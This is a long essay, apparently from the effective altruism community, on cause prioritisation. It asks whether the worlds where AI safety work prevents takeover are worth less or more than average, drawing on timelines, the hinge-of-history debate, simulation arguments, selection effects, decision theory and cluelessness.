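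There are several reasons to fear that high-capability worlds are nearly hopeless. Garfinkel lists three kinds of protection: better knowledge of how to make AI safe, better defences such as monitoring and shutdown, and constraints such as licensing or limits on who can get chips. The more protection a world needs, the closer it is to a waterfall scenario. High-capability worlds may also have fewer protections available, since limits on chips do little to contain very efficient software. Garfinkel also mentions speculative arguments that alignment problems could ease at first, then become more severe and harder to detect as AI improves.

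On the other hand, protections can partly replace one another, and many would help without being sufficient. Garfinkel's examples include unenforced safety standards, voluntary pauses and moderately reliable tests. Garfinkel expects the risk to rise as dangerous systems appear and later fall as protections improve. Even weak measures could lower the peak risk or make it fall sooner. Since AI could also help with safety research, effort may matter across quite a wide range of difficulty.

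How much safety work can lower the risk in a world also depends on the kind of work. In a world where an agreement to stop building more capable systems would succeed, even the most alignment research people could feasibly do might not be enough. People who put the risk in high-capability worlds at 95% or more should expect ordinary technical research to do little there, but they could still give those worlds extra weight when judging work on such an agreement.

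### Short and long timelines

Some people argue that safety work should concentrate on the possibility that very advanced AI arrives soon, because few people are prepared for it and the risk of takeover would be higher. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* replies that this argument leaves out how valuable the future would be if the work succeeded. The note compares the leverage of work aimed at three timelines, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. Leverage here means the expected impact of the work if that timeline turns out to be right.

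For work against takeover, the formula is

takeover impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without takeover

This is the first term of the two-term formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*, applied to one timeline at a time. Value runs from 0 for a future after an AI takeover to 1 for the best achievable future.

Safety work could reduce risk more if timelines are longer, because people would have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. A slower takeoff might also give safety groups time to use large numbers of AI workers that are still under human control. But in these cases there would probably be less risk to remove, and governments and other funders would be doing more about it.

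Later timelines could also raise or lower the value of the future. They probably mean a slower takeoff, since whatever makes AI hard to improve would delay its arrival and slow its progress afterwards. Institutions would then have more warning of pandemics, coups and other dangers. They would also have 8 to 18 more years of progress in science and philosophy to draw on. But an authoritarian government would have more time to catch up, and Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead by 2045. Humanity might also spend more years in a dangerous period before superintelligence could help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

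Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated how valuable the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one, then multiplied together the chances of avoiding various obstacles to such a future. The obstacles included rule by fewer than 20 people, another global catastrophe, leaders whose values aren't good enough, and a failure to reflect carefully or to bargain with people who want different things.

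| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Will and Mia both give 2035 the highest value. The main problem with 2027 is that a few people might seize power during a fast takeoff, and the main problem with 2045 is the influence of authoritarian governments. Mia's figures are three to five times as high as Will's, but this hardly affects the comparison between timelines, which depends only on the ratios within each row.

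The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value for Mia and 1.54 times for Will. If someone could remove one percentage point of risk on the 2035 timeline, they would have to remove more than 1.29 or 1.54 points on the 2027 timeline to do more good there. For work aimed at 2045 to be preferable to work aimed at 2035, its risk reduction would have to be 58% to 93% larger.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet the condition for 2027. Their skills would be scarce, and there would be little time to train anyone else. But new projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly, so Forethought advises funders to plan for timelines closer to 2035.

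A donor can also invest money and spend it later. At 5% a year after inflation, it would grow by 48% in eight years. If a dollar could buy as much risk reduction in 2035 as in 2027, spending aimed at 2027 would have to be 1.9 to 2.3 times as effective as spending aimed at 2035 for the two timelines to break even. But other funders may already have paid for the best projects by 2035, so this probably overstates the advantage of waiting.

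### How much weight the timeline estimates can bear

Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The authors initially expected longer timelines to have better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They consider their numbers less important than the general point that the value of the future belongs in the calculation.

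This caution seems right. The estimates differ by 29% to 54% between 2027 and 2035, while the amount of risk a particular person can remove could easily differ by several times. For most people, the choice will depend more on what they can do on each timeline than on how good the future would be.

The estimates also leave out the link between capability and value. The authors assume that once people have avoided the obstacles, a near-best future is equally likely on every timeline, and they score that future as 1. This treats the best outcome in a 2027 world as no better than the best in a 2035 world. But AI might arrive early because algorithms are easy to improve, which could be a sign that AI can eventually become much more capable. If this made near-best futures in 2027 worlds more than 29% better, Mia's ranking of the two dates would reverse, and Will's would reverse above 54%.

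Suppose the three timelines are equally likely and the risk of takeover is 40% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 10% for 2045. If a programme cuts each risk by the same proportion, the adjustment factor is 1.05 on Mia's estimates and 0.98 on Will's. The future in the riskiest timeline is neither the best nor much worse than average, so the simple product is almost exactly right.

These figures measure only leverage, so anyone choosing between timelines must also multiply by how likely each one is. Evidence that AI research is speeding up makes 2027 more likely without making work aimed at it more effective. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 could reasonably concentrate on it even if their work would remove only half as much risk in that case.

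Forethought tentatively favours focusing on a 2045 timeline for work that improves the future without preventing AI takeover, such as guarding against coups. These improvements matter only if humanity keeps control, which Forethought considers more likely on longer timelines. One reason it gives for doubt is that current AI models learn from human writing and may be easier to align than whatever replaces them. AI safety researchers also have close ties to today's leading companies, and could lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

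### Whether people today could be so influential

The formulas so far assume that people alive now can affect the whole future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that this would put us in an extremely unusual position. He calls a time influential if spending a given amount of resources directly, instead of investing them, would do a lot of expected good. He doubts that, in a civilisation with an astronomical number of people, we are among the most influential who will ever live.

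In his first argument, he treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million.

Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a randomised trial with a result at the usual threshold of statistical significance, that ratio is about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI could be millions of times stronger than such a trial. He thinks it more likely that people who believe they live at the decisive moment have made a mistake, perhaps because present events seem more important than distant ones.

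MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and had moral beliefs that seem terrible now, so that person would have done better to pass money on to us. Later generations will probably know much more than we do. Money invested at 5% a year also grows 17,000-fold in two centuries, so he thinks altruists should generally invest their resources for later use.

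He accepts that some features of the present favour early influence. Humanity still lives on one planet, so any one group controls a relatively large share of all resources. Growth is also unusually fast and can't last, since even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts would also apply to the next few centuries, so they don't show that now is the best time to act.

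The case for waiting is limited in AI safety because savings can't prevent a takeover that has already happened. MacAskill accounts for this separately by discounting future spending for the chance that it comes too late. If that chance is 50%, money is worth saving only if it would do at least twice as much good later, provided it comes in time.

### Replies to the argument from improbability

Toby Ord objected to the starting probability in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the argument. If extinction or a permanent lock-in of values happens early, it can't happen again later, so Ord gives earlier times a higher probability. He uses a rule that if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is about 1/n. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance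 of about one in 2,000 for the next century. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so if we measure history in lives, the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% on a slightly different version of the rule.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under the rule, the first person who ever lived would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord answered that the rule is meant for events that prevent later ones, and one person's strength doesn't prevent a later person from being stronger. He also admitted that the rule has a weakness, since it would have led people to expect a decisive event long before now. But the uniform starting probability has an odd result too, since it almost rules out extinction in the next century before anyone looks at the evidence.

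*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) makes a different objection. People who think this is a decisive time usually think so because humanity might soon die out, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars. If we are unsure how many people there will be, we should average the chance of being among the most influential over the possible numbers. With a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the average chance is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

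Most of that increase comes from worlds with short futures, while the value of safety work comes from worlds whose futures would be long. But a world may have a short future only because nobody prevented a catastrophe. The people in that world could have been enormously influential, since the number of later lives depended on what they did.

Mogensen also doubts that influence grows over time, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill avoids this problem by counting some early influence as investment, but the boundary between investment and direct spending is unclear. He counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet suggests that shaping a society's values through religion might be direct spending. If investment meant any use of resources for distant benefits, it would include nearly all work on the long-run future, including AI safety.

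The effect of the improbability argument on the adjustment factor depends on which starting probability one accepts. Suppose the high-capability future in the two-world example is worth ten times as much because it has ten times as many people. On the uniform view, the chance that we are in a position to influence it is a tenth as large. Equally strong evidence in both worlds raises both chances but leaves the tenfold gap, as long as the chances remain small. The risk we can expect to remove in the high-capability world then falls from 3 points to 0.3, relative to the 0.5 points in the other world, and the adjustment factor falls from 1.58 to 0.80. On Ord's view, the chance depends on how many people have already lived, which is the same in both worlds, so the factor stays at 1.58.

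MacAskill's conclusion need not undermine the case for AI safety work as a whole. In the 2019 post, he tentatively estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance that this is the most influential time. He thought even 0.1% might be enough, given the stakes, to make work on the long-run future better than work with only short-term benefits.

### The simulation argument

An advanced civilisation might run detailed simulations of its ancestors. If most people who seem to live in our century are inside such simulations, we probably are too. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris cites an estimate by Bostrom that the probability is on the order of 20%. A 20% probability in every world would reduce the value of safety work by about a fifth without changing the adjustment factor. But civilisations with vast futures would have more computers to run simulations on, so the probability may be higher in the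 worlds that seem most valuable.

Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) sets this out formally. Let N be the amount of experience in the future as a multiple of the experience on Earth in the next century or two. Let F be the share of future computation, measured by the experience it produces, that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage. In a simplified version of Tomasik's model,

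probability that we are not in a simulation = 1/(1 + F × N)

Tomasik assumes that most simulations don't have a long future, since running many short ones takes no more computing power than running one long one. The expected size of the future we can affect is therefore N/(1 + F × N). With Tomasik's guess of one in a million for F, a future with N at one million counts as 500,000. A future a thousand times larger counts as 999,001, and no future can count for more than a million.

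This formula has the same shape as the bounded value function x/(x + 1) from the discussion of the Saturation View. If N is one million in the low-capability world and ten million in the high-capability one, the adjustment factor falls from 1.58 to 1.21. If both numbers are a thousand times larger, the factor is almost exactly 1. The result is very sensitive to F, which Tomasik thinks could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵. At 10⁻¹⁵, the discount would barely affect either of the smaller futures.

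Even with this limit, Tomasik estimates that work on the far future does about 10 million times as much good as short-term help. He multiplies the limit of a million by 10,000 because future experiences might be more intense and easier to improve, then divides by 1,000 because distant effects are harder to control. He considers all these figures rough guesses.

Carl Shulman, another commenter on MacAskill's post, replied that simulations don't reduce the influence of the people who really do live early. Suppose those people can affect 10⁶⁰ later lives, and simulators run 10⁵⁰ copies of them, each of whom can affect only their own life. Anyone who reasons as the real people do will make the same choice, so the real people's influence still accounts for nearly all the expected value of acting well. Shulman accepted that his conclusion would change if most of history's value lay inside simulations.

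Tomasik reaches a similar view by treating a choice as one that all of a person's copies make together. The real copies still affect the whole future, so safety work in the high-capability world keeps its full value and the adjustment factor stays at 1.58. Short-term help becomes more valuable instead, because every copy can provide it. Safety work and short-term help compare as they did before, but the reason to give high-capability worlds less weight is gone.

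## Errors that come from reasoning about selected worlds

People who accept that some worlds deserve extra weight often advise supposing that we are in a world where our work matters and planning for that world. The advice is useful shorthand, but it can lead people to believe things they have no evidence for.

### Treating a weight as a probability

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) recommends that people working on one of several factors that multiply together act as if they are optimistic about the others. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Work that improves the future helps only if humanity survives, so nine tenths of its expected benefit comes from the world where the chance is 90%. The people doing this work should therefore design it mainly for that world, even though the chance that they live there is still one half.

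People can easily mistake a scenario's share of the expected benefit for its probability. Suppose a safety organisation estimates a 20% chance of extremely capable AI within two years and an 80% chance that it takes about ten. Its research would do five times as much good in the first case. The short timeline contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the long one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so 56% of the benefit comes from the short timeline. The director concludes that the staff should "assume we have two years", even though the chance of that is still only 20%.

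The organisation then has to decide whether to spend all its savings now. Doing so would add 3 units of benefit if AI arrives within two years and lose 2 units if it doesn't, because there would be no money left. With a 20% probability of the short timeline, the expected result is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2, a loss of 1 unit. But if the director uses 56% as the probability, spending the money seems to gain about 0.8 units. This counts the stakes twice, because the figures of 3 and 2 already allow for how much is at stake on each timeline.

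If the director would refuse an even-odds bet that AI will arrive within two years, the organisation shouldn't budget, hire or advise governments as though that were more likely than not.

### Stacking convenient assumptions

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against a related habit. Someone hears a strong argument that their plan for making AI safe can't work, and replies that if the argument is right, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well assume it is wrong. They then treat the next unwelcome fact the same way. Yudkowsky thought that expected value could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who make them rarely keep count.

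Each assumption a plan adds makes it less likely that all of them hold, and the chance falls quickly. A plan that needs one assumption with a 30% chance of being true may be a reasonable gamble. If it needs five such assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about one in 400. Listing the assumptions and multiplying their probabilities is a good check, especially if the person also estimates how much a less ambitious plan would achieve without them.

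Yudkowsky also expected that if humanity survived, it would be because of a surprise that nobody had planned around. He thought the people best able to use it would be those who had kept their resources, their judgement and other people's trust by facing the situation as it was.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a reply to Yudkowsky, and it summarises his view as being that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. On that measure, doubling the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1. The reply accepts this goal for the sake of argument but finds Yudkowsky's attitude of "dying with dignity" demotivating. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead, a term from card games. A losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and the player acts as if one of them is coming.

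The comparison with card players is helpful up to a point. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 99.9%, and a 10% chance that it is only 50%. If a programme raises the odds of survival by a tenth in either case, about 96% of its expected benefit comes from the more hopeful case, so the pessimist should work mainly with that case in mind. But card players know which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who relies entirely on one of those ways may ruin others, for instance by deceiving people whose help would later have been decisive.

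### Valuing each option in a different world

At Tremlett's symposium, David Manheim asked how much the case for improving the future, rather than protecting it, depends on conditional value, meaning value given that we are in a particular kind of world. Someone might argue that if powerful AI is easy to build and hard to make safe, humanity is doomed whatever we do, so people should concentrate on worlds where a good outcome is possible. Or they might turn to improving the future because they think AI will probably be safe.

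One participant answered that the case rests on ordinary expected value. They thought people could do a lot to make AI safer and spent most of their time on it, but expected more from improving the future because the best futures are so much better than the default. Greg Colbourn thought the case relied heavily on conditional value, which he found unsatisfactory for anyone who wants their friends and family to survive. He would put every effort into a moratorium on superintelligence and leave other problems until people had more time.

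MacAskill replied that postponing other problems often works, but not always. Some people already have a lot of power, so AI could help them seize control before it could take control by itself. Colbourn thought that the gap might be only a few months and that those people would then lose power to the AI anyway. The two disagree mostly about how AI will develop, and people with the same moral views could still disagree about that.

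Another participant suggested that if AI safety work is doomed to fail, people should support global health programmes instead. But this applies the assumption of doom to AI safety and not to global health. If AI kills everyone, it also kills the people those programmes saved. Suppose a programme saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, and there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. The expected gain is then 35 years of life instead of 60. Global health might still be the better choice, but the comparison has to value both options in the same worlds, with the same probabilities. The participant accepted this reply.

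### How selecting on survival changes other beliefs

Anyone who works on the quality of the future has to think about worlds where humanity survives. If survival is likely, most of these worlds look much like the one people already expect. If survival is unlikely, something unusual probably explains why humanity survived. For example, a terrorist attack on data centres might have halted AI development, a small group might have seized power, or civilisation might have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge.

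Suppose there is a 5% chance of an upheaval like these, and humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving one. If the chance of survival without an upheaval is 80%, only about 3% of surviving worlds have had one. If the chance of survival without an upheaval is 1%, the share rises to 72%. The upheaval is equally likely in both cases, but in the second, few worlds without one survive.

Selected worlds are harder to plan for. People have little experience of them, so familiar trends and models are poor guides. They also differ more from each other. For example, humanity might survive because governments were unexpectedly wise and acted on early warnings, or because they were unexpectedly foolish and fought a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Moving power from AI companies to governments could improve the future in the first case and make it worse in the second.

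An upheaval can also undo earlier work. Even a carefully drafted law does nothing for the long-run future if the state that passed it no longer exists. It therefore helps to write short histories of how humanity might survive, then check whether a programme's laws, institutions or trained staff would still exist at the end of each one. If they would last only in the histories that seem least likely, the programme is worth much less than it first appeared.

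Forethought, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, treats survival as a hopeful sign of a civilisation's competence. This inference is most convincing when competence separates survivors from the rest. If nearly every competent civilisation fails too, survival may owe more to an accident or a disaster than to competence.

Even if humanity is unlikely to survive, the worlds where it does may be otherwise ordinary. Suppose survival depends only on the random numbers that developers use to start training one AI system, and 1% of those numbers lead to a safe result. The surviving worlds would then be ordinary except for that luck. So when someone assumes humanity survives, how much they should change their other beliefs depends on why they expected it to fail.

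Even moral beliefs can change. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that humans are special in some deep way. If humans are special, this person thinks there is a 10% chance that animals matter as much as people do, and a 45% chance that nobody can build a machine as clever as a human. If humans are not special, these chances are 80% and 10%. The person's overall credence that animals matter as much as people is

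0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%

Now suppose the person also thinks that humanity will survive only if such machines are impossible. The chance that humans are special and humanity survives is 0.3 × 45%, or 13.5%. The chance that humans are not special and humanity survives is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Given survival, then, the probability that humans are special is 13.5/20.5, or 66%, and the credence that animals matter as much as people becomes

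0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 80% = 34%

The credence has fallen from 59% to 34% because the calculation now covers only worlds where humanity survives, and in most of those worlds humans are special. The person has learned nothing about animals. 34% is the right figure for a project that helps animals only if humanity survives, such as protecting them in a future space civilisation. For a decision about farm animals today, which matters whether or not humanity survives, the person should keep using 59%.

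### Whether one's own choice is evidence

Trammell's argument that a successful rescue is bad news about the world rescued does not require anyone to treat their choices as evidence. It weights each world by its probability multiplied by how much the programme lowers the risk there, which both main theories of rational choice allow. The theories differ over whether the decision to run the programme should also change the probabilities of the worlds.

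According to causal decision theory, people should judge an action by what it would cause. When they compare actions, their beliefs about anything the actions can't affect, such as how well their society was run beforehand, should stay the same. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken, so they also count what the action would reveal.

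In MacAskill and Trammell's two equally likely worlds, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe 2% in the well-run world, while Flourishing is 1% and the risk 38% in the badly-run one. A large funder could cut the risk by a tenth in either world. The table gives the expected value of the future, as a share of the best feasible one, if such funders support safety work 60% of the time in badly-run worlds, where danger is easier to see, and 40% of the time in well-run ones.

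| How the funder reasons | Funds safety work | Does not fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only what the choice causes | 9.66% | 9.62% |
| Also treats the choice as evidence | 7.9% | 11.4% |

Funding the work comes out slightly better on the causal calculation, as it should, because the work lowers the risk in both worlds. It looks much worse on the simple evidential calculation, because funding the work suggests that the world is badly run. The evidential result seems absurd, since refusing to fund the work would not make the society any wiser.

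Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reply that the simple calculation leaves out what the funder already knows, such as what they have read in the news and how worried they are. If those facts explain why funders in badly run worlds give more, the final decision adds no information, and the probabilities should be the same whether or not the funder gives. The two theories then agree. So a funder tempted to treat a donation as bad news should ask whether making it would tell them anything new.

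Sometimes it would, because other people may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose two AI companies face the same decision about slowing down. If one slows down, the risk of catastrophe falls by 2 percentage points, and if both do, it falls by 10. The first company thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will slow down, whatever it does itself. By its causal effects alone, its own slowdown removes

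0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 points

But if the companies think very alike, the first company's decision could be strong evidence about its rival's. Suppose the first company would put the chance that its rival slows down at 90% if it slows down itself and 10% if it doesn't. The expected reduction in risk is then 9.2 points if the first company slows down and 0.2 if it doesn't, a difference of 9. A company that follows evidential decision theory should therefore give slowing down more than twice as much credit, even if the rival never learns of its decision. Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, so anyone using the larger figure should say that it depends on evidential decision theory.

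### When the correlation is too uncertain to estimate

Uncertainty about a probability can lower the value of work as well as making that value harder to judge. As with alignment, work to make the future very good achieves little if the outcome is already settled, even when nobody knows which way. In Forethought's model, where a unit of effort always shifts the odds by the same proportion, the expected gain is proportional to

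average chance × (1 − average chance) − variance

where the variance measures how widely the person's estimates of the true chance are spread. With Forethought's own best guess at that spread, the expected gain falls by about 60%.

Some people think the uncertainty goes too deep for any such correction. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that to justify an action by its total consequences, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would rank it above the alternative. We have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and DiGiovanni thinks it always is. We haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes, and we can describe the others only in broad terms such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers futures of very different value. On this argument, we are never justified in preferring one action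 to another by its effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times.

An earlier post in the same series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), represents an action's value as a range instead of a single number. If one action is better on some reasonable ways of filling in the unknowns and worse on others, we should not rank them. This is different from thinking that they are equally good. If someone found two careers exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for one would settle the choice, but it wouldn't help someone who can't compare being a doctor with being a musician.

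History gives this argument some support. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because nobody had yet thought of the benefits of science. More recently, people who warned about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found AI companies. Either case could make someone doubt that we have now thought of nearly all the relevant considerations.

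MacAskill and others have suggested that the consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out in expectation, since they could be good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think they cancel exactly, and that discovering one new consequence should change our beliefs about the rest. The second point is weaker, because a future discovery could raise or lower our estimate, and that possibility is no reason to change it now. DiGiovanni's stronger point is that we have conflicting evidence and no principled way to weigh it.

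Another objection is that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts this but says it doesn't give them an impartial reason for their choice. They could choose on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion, which don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe. But someone who still wants to compare programmes by their long-run effects can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate the correlation between risk and value. Leaving out the adjustment factor gives the same answer as setting it to exactly 1, and there is no special reason to believe that figure either.

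A range can still settle some decisions. Suppose safety work is ten times as good as another programme according to the simple product, and the adjustment factor could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6. Safety work is then between 2 and 16 times as good, so the funder doesn't need to know the factor more precisely. If the simple product is only three, the range is 0.6 to 4.8, and the correlation could change the decision.

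DiGiovanni would say that an honest range is much wider and includes the possibility that safety work does more harm than good. How someone responds to that should affect what they fund. People who set aside the consequences they can't judge have more reason to favour work with near-term benefits. Those who think they can always make a best guess should include even very speculative considerations. Others might agree with DiGiovanni about most programmes but make an exception for saving money until the evidence improves.

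## Adding up the effects and comparing AI safety with other work

A badly run society can also have extremely capable AI, so a full estimate of the adjustment factor has to combine both influences. The simplest way is to assume they are independent and their effects multiply.

MacAskill and Trammell's well-run and badly run worlds give a factor of 0.19 by themselves. Suppose that a low algorithmic ceiling halves the risk and cuts the value of the future to a tenth, while a high one multiplies the risk by 1.5 and the value by 1.9. If the two ceilings are equally likely, the capability link gives a factor of 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 1.9), or 1.45. Combining the links gives four equally likely worlds. The last two columns assume a programme that cuts risk by the same proportion in every world.

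| World | Risk | Value if it survives | Share of saved worlds | Share of the programme's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run, low ceiling | 1% | 1.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Well run, high ceiling | 3% | 36.1% | 4% | 49% |
| Badly run, low ceiling | 19% | 0.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Badly run, high ceiling | 57% | 1.9% | 71% | 49% |

The average risk is still 20% and the average value is still 10%, but a saved world is worth only about 2.8%. The combined factor is therefore 0.28, which is 0.19 times 1.45. But 98% of the benefit comes from high-ceiling worlds, so a safety organisation that accepted these numbers should still design its work mainly for very capable AI.

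A weaker governance link reverses the result. If well-run worlds have a 15% risk and 12% Flourishing, and badly run worlds have a 25% risk and 8% Flourishing, the governance factor is 0.95 and the total is 1.38.

### What decides whether the total exceeds 1

When each influence has two equally likely states, the total is

(1 + a × b) × (1 − c × d)

Here a and b are the proportions by which the ceiling moves risk and value above or below their averages, and c and d are the same proportions for governance. In the example, a is 0.5 and b is 0.9. In the harsh version c and d are both 0.9, and in the mild version c is 0.25 and d is 0.2.

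With this capability link, the total exceeds 1 as long as c × d is below 0.31. For example, the two links cancel if badly run societies face about 3.5 times the risk of well-run ones, and well-run societies have futures worth about 3.5 times as much.

Making high-ceiling futures even richer would barely raise the capability factor, because b is already close to its maximum of 1. The factor depends much more on how strongly the ceiling affects risk. If the ceiling moved risk by only 10% in either direction, the factor would fall from 1.45 to 1.09. If governance is as important as in the harsh version, no independent capability link can bring the total above 0.5, because the risk in badly run worlds already averages 38% and a high ceiling can multiply it by at most 2.6 before it reaches 100%.

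The independence assumption may be the least safe one. Suppose alignment is so hard in high-ceiling worlds that being careful barely helps, so well-run and badly run societies both face a 30% risk there. If everything else in the table stays the same, the average risk is still 20%, but the factor rises from 0.28 to 1.43 because many more of the saved worlds now have both good government and a high ceiling.

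A reader of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) similarly argued that the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a software feedback loop seem largely unrelated to how good the future would be. MacAskill replied that if your work prevented a catastrophe, then alignment was possible but nobody else had done enough, and such a world is probably "pretty messed up". This is a fair reason to expect safety work to achieve less in well-run worlds, where others have already done the obvious things. But the effect could be small. If a programme removes 5% of the risk in well-run worlds and 10% in badly run ones, the mild governance factor falls from 0.95 to 0.89.

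Another reader suggested competition as a further common cause. Rivalry between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of human progress, so a world that needed saving might be unusually dynamic. MacAskill agreed, with caveats, that this was true of the past but doubted that it would hold in the future. Liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and that advantage disappears once every society has made the main discoveries. He is still unsure whether central control would be better or worse for the distant future. If competition moved both risk and value by 20%, it would multiply the total by only 1.04.

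### Safety work and work on better futures

MacAskill and Trammell's main purpose in their essay for Forethought was to compare work on Surviving with work on Flourishing, such as deciding what rights digital minds should have. With S at 80% and F at 10%, one percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one point of S. They prefer to compare equal shares of each problem. Removing 1% of the risk gains 0.02% of the value of the best feasible future, while removing 1% of the shortfall in Flourishing gains 0.72%, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

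S × (1 − F) / [(1 − S) × F]

The ratio exceeds 1 whenever S is greater than F. In a comment on another forum's copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill pointed out that if F is 10% or less, Flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk is below 90%, though his argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. If F is 10% and the risk is 50%, the ratio is 9. The estimates that he and Trammell consider reasonable give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and their own judgement is about 100.

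They also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two differences roughly cancel. With the adjustment factor, the ratio rises from 36 to about 130 in the harsh four-world model and falls to about 26 in the mild one, so Flourishing comes out ahead in both.

To reverse the ranking, saved worlds would have to be worth 36 times the average, or 360% of the value of the best feasible future. When the average risk is 20%, that multiple also can't exceed five. Even at the bottom of MacAskill and Trammell's range, where S is 65% and F is 50%, saved worlds would have to be worth about 93% of the best feasible future.

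Tractability could reverse it much more easily. If Flourishing is only 10 times as neglected and 1,000 times less tractable, the ratio of 36 falls to 0.36, and safety work is nearly three times as good. The adjustment factor could then determine which is better, since the harsh model would raise the ratio to 1.3 and the mild one would lower it to 0.26.

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, tractability is probably the reason. A company can fund alignment research on its own, but fair rules for space or digital minds need many governments to agree. Work on new problems also takes years to pay off, and the essay, written in August 2025, describes this work as comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away. The recent evidence that AI research is getting faster makes this objection more serious.

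Their main reason for hope is that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked just as intractable a decade earlier. They also argue that tractability varies less than people expect. If doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. They think few problems are that intractable. But this is in tension with their own estimate, which implies that Flourishing is at least ten times less tractable than Surviving.

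The estimate of neglectedness is also open to dispute. MacAskill and Trammell expect spending on survival to grow, because the value that US agencies put on a life implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone dying. At Tremlett's symposium, Tremlett and another participant doubted that a figure designed for small safety decisions could support that conclusion. Tyler John suggested that work on the long-run trajectory is a grab for power by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. Since powerful people already compete for power, such work may be less neglected than it looks, unless it concerns decisions that nobody will fight over until much later.

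A reader objected that surviving this century is not enough if later risk stays high. MacAskill replied that high later risk lowers the value of work on Surviving and on Flourishing equally. That is true of the average level of later risk, but Forethought accepts in a footnote to its essay that saved worlds probably face more later risk than others, which lowers only the value of work on Surviving.

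### When it is enough to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would rule out most work on Flourishing. *Beyond Existential Risk* states the rule more exactly: in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that does nearly the most good overall must also do nearly the most good by making catastrophe less likely. The paper argues that this would hold if Dichotomy were true, meaning that futures were always either excellent or nearly worthless.

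One argument for Dichotomy is that wealth will make people more generous. Most selfish wants can be fully satisfied, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything else on it. The paper replies that some selfish wants have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest, they can use any amount of resources. People who want to do good may also be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

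The adjustment factor would still be 0.28, not 1, if Dichotomy were true and every future were worth either 100% or nothing. A Flourishing of 1% would then mean a one in a hundred chance of an excellent future, and the four-world table would stay the same. Maxipok misleads people who count only the next catastrophe, but someone who applied it carefully would get the same answer, because a world that escapes an AI takeover and later becomes worthless doesn't count as an acceptable outcome.

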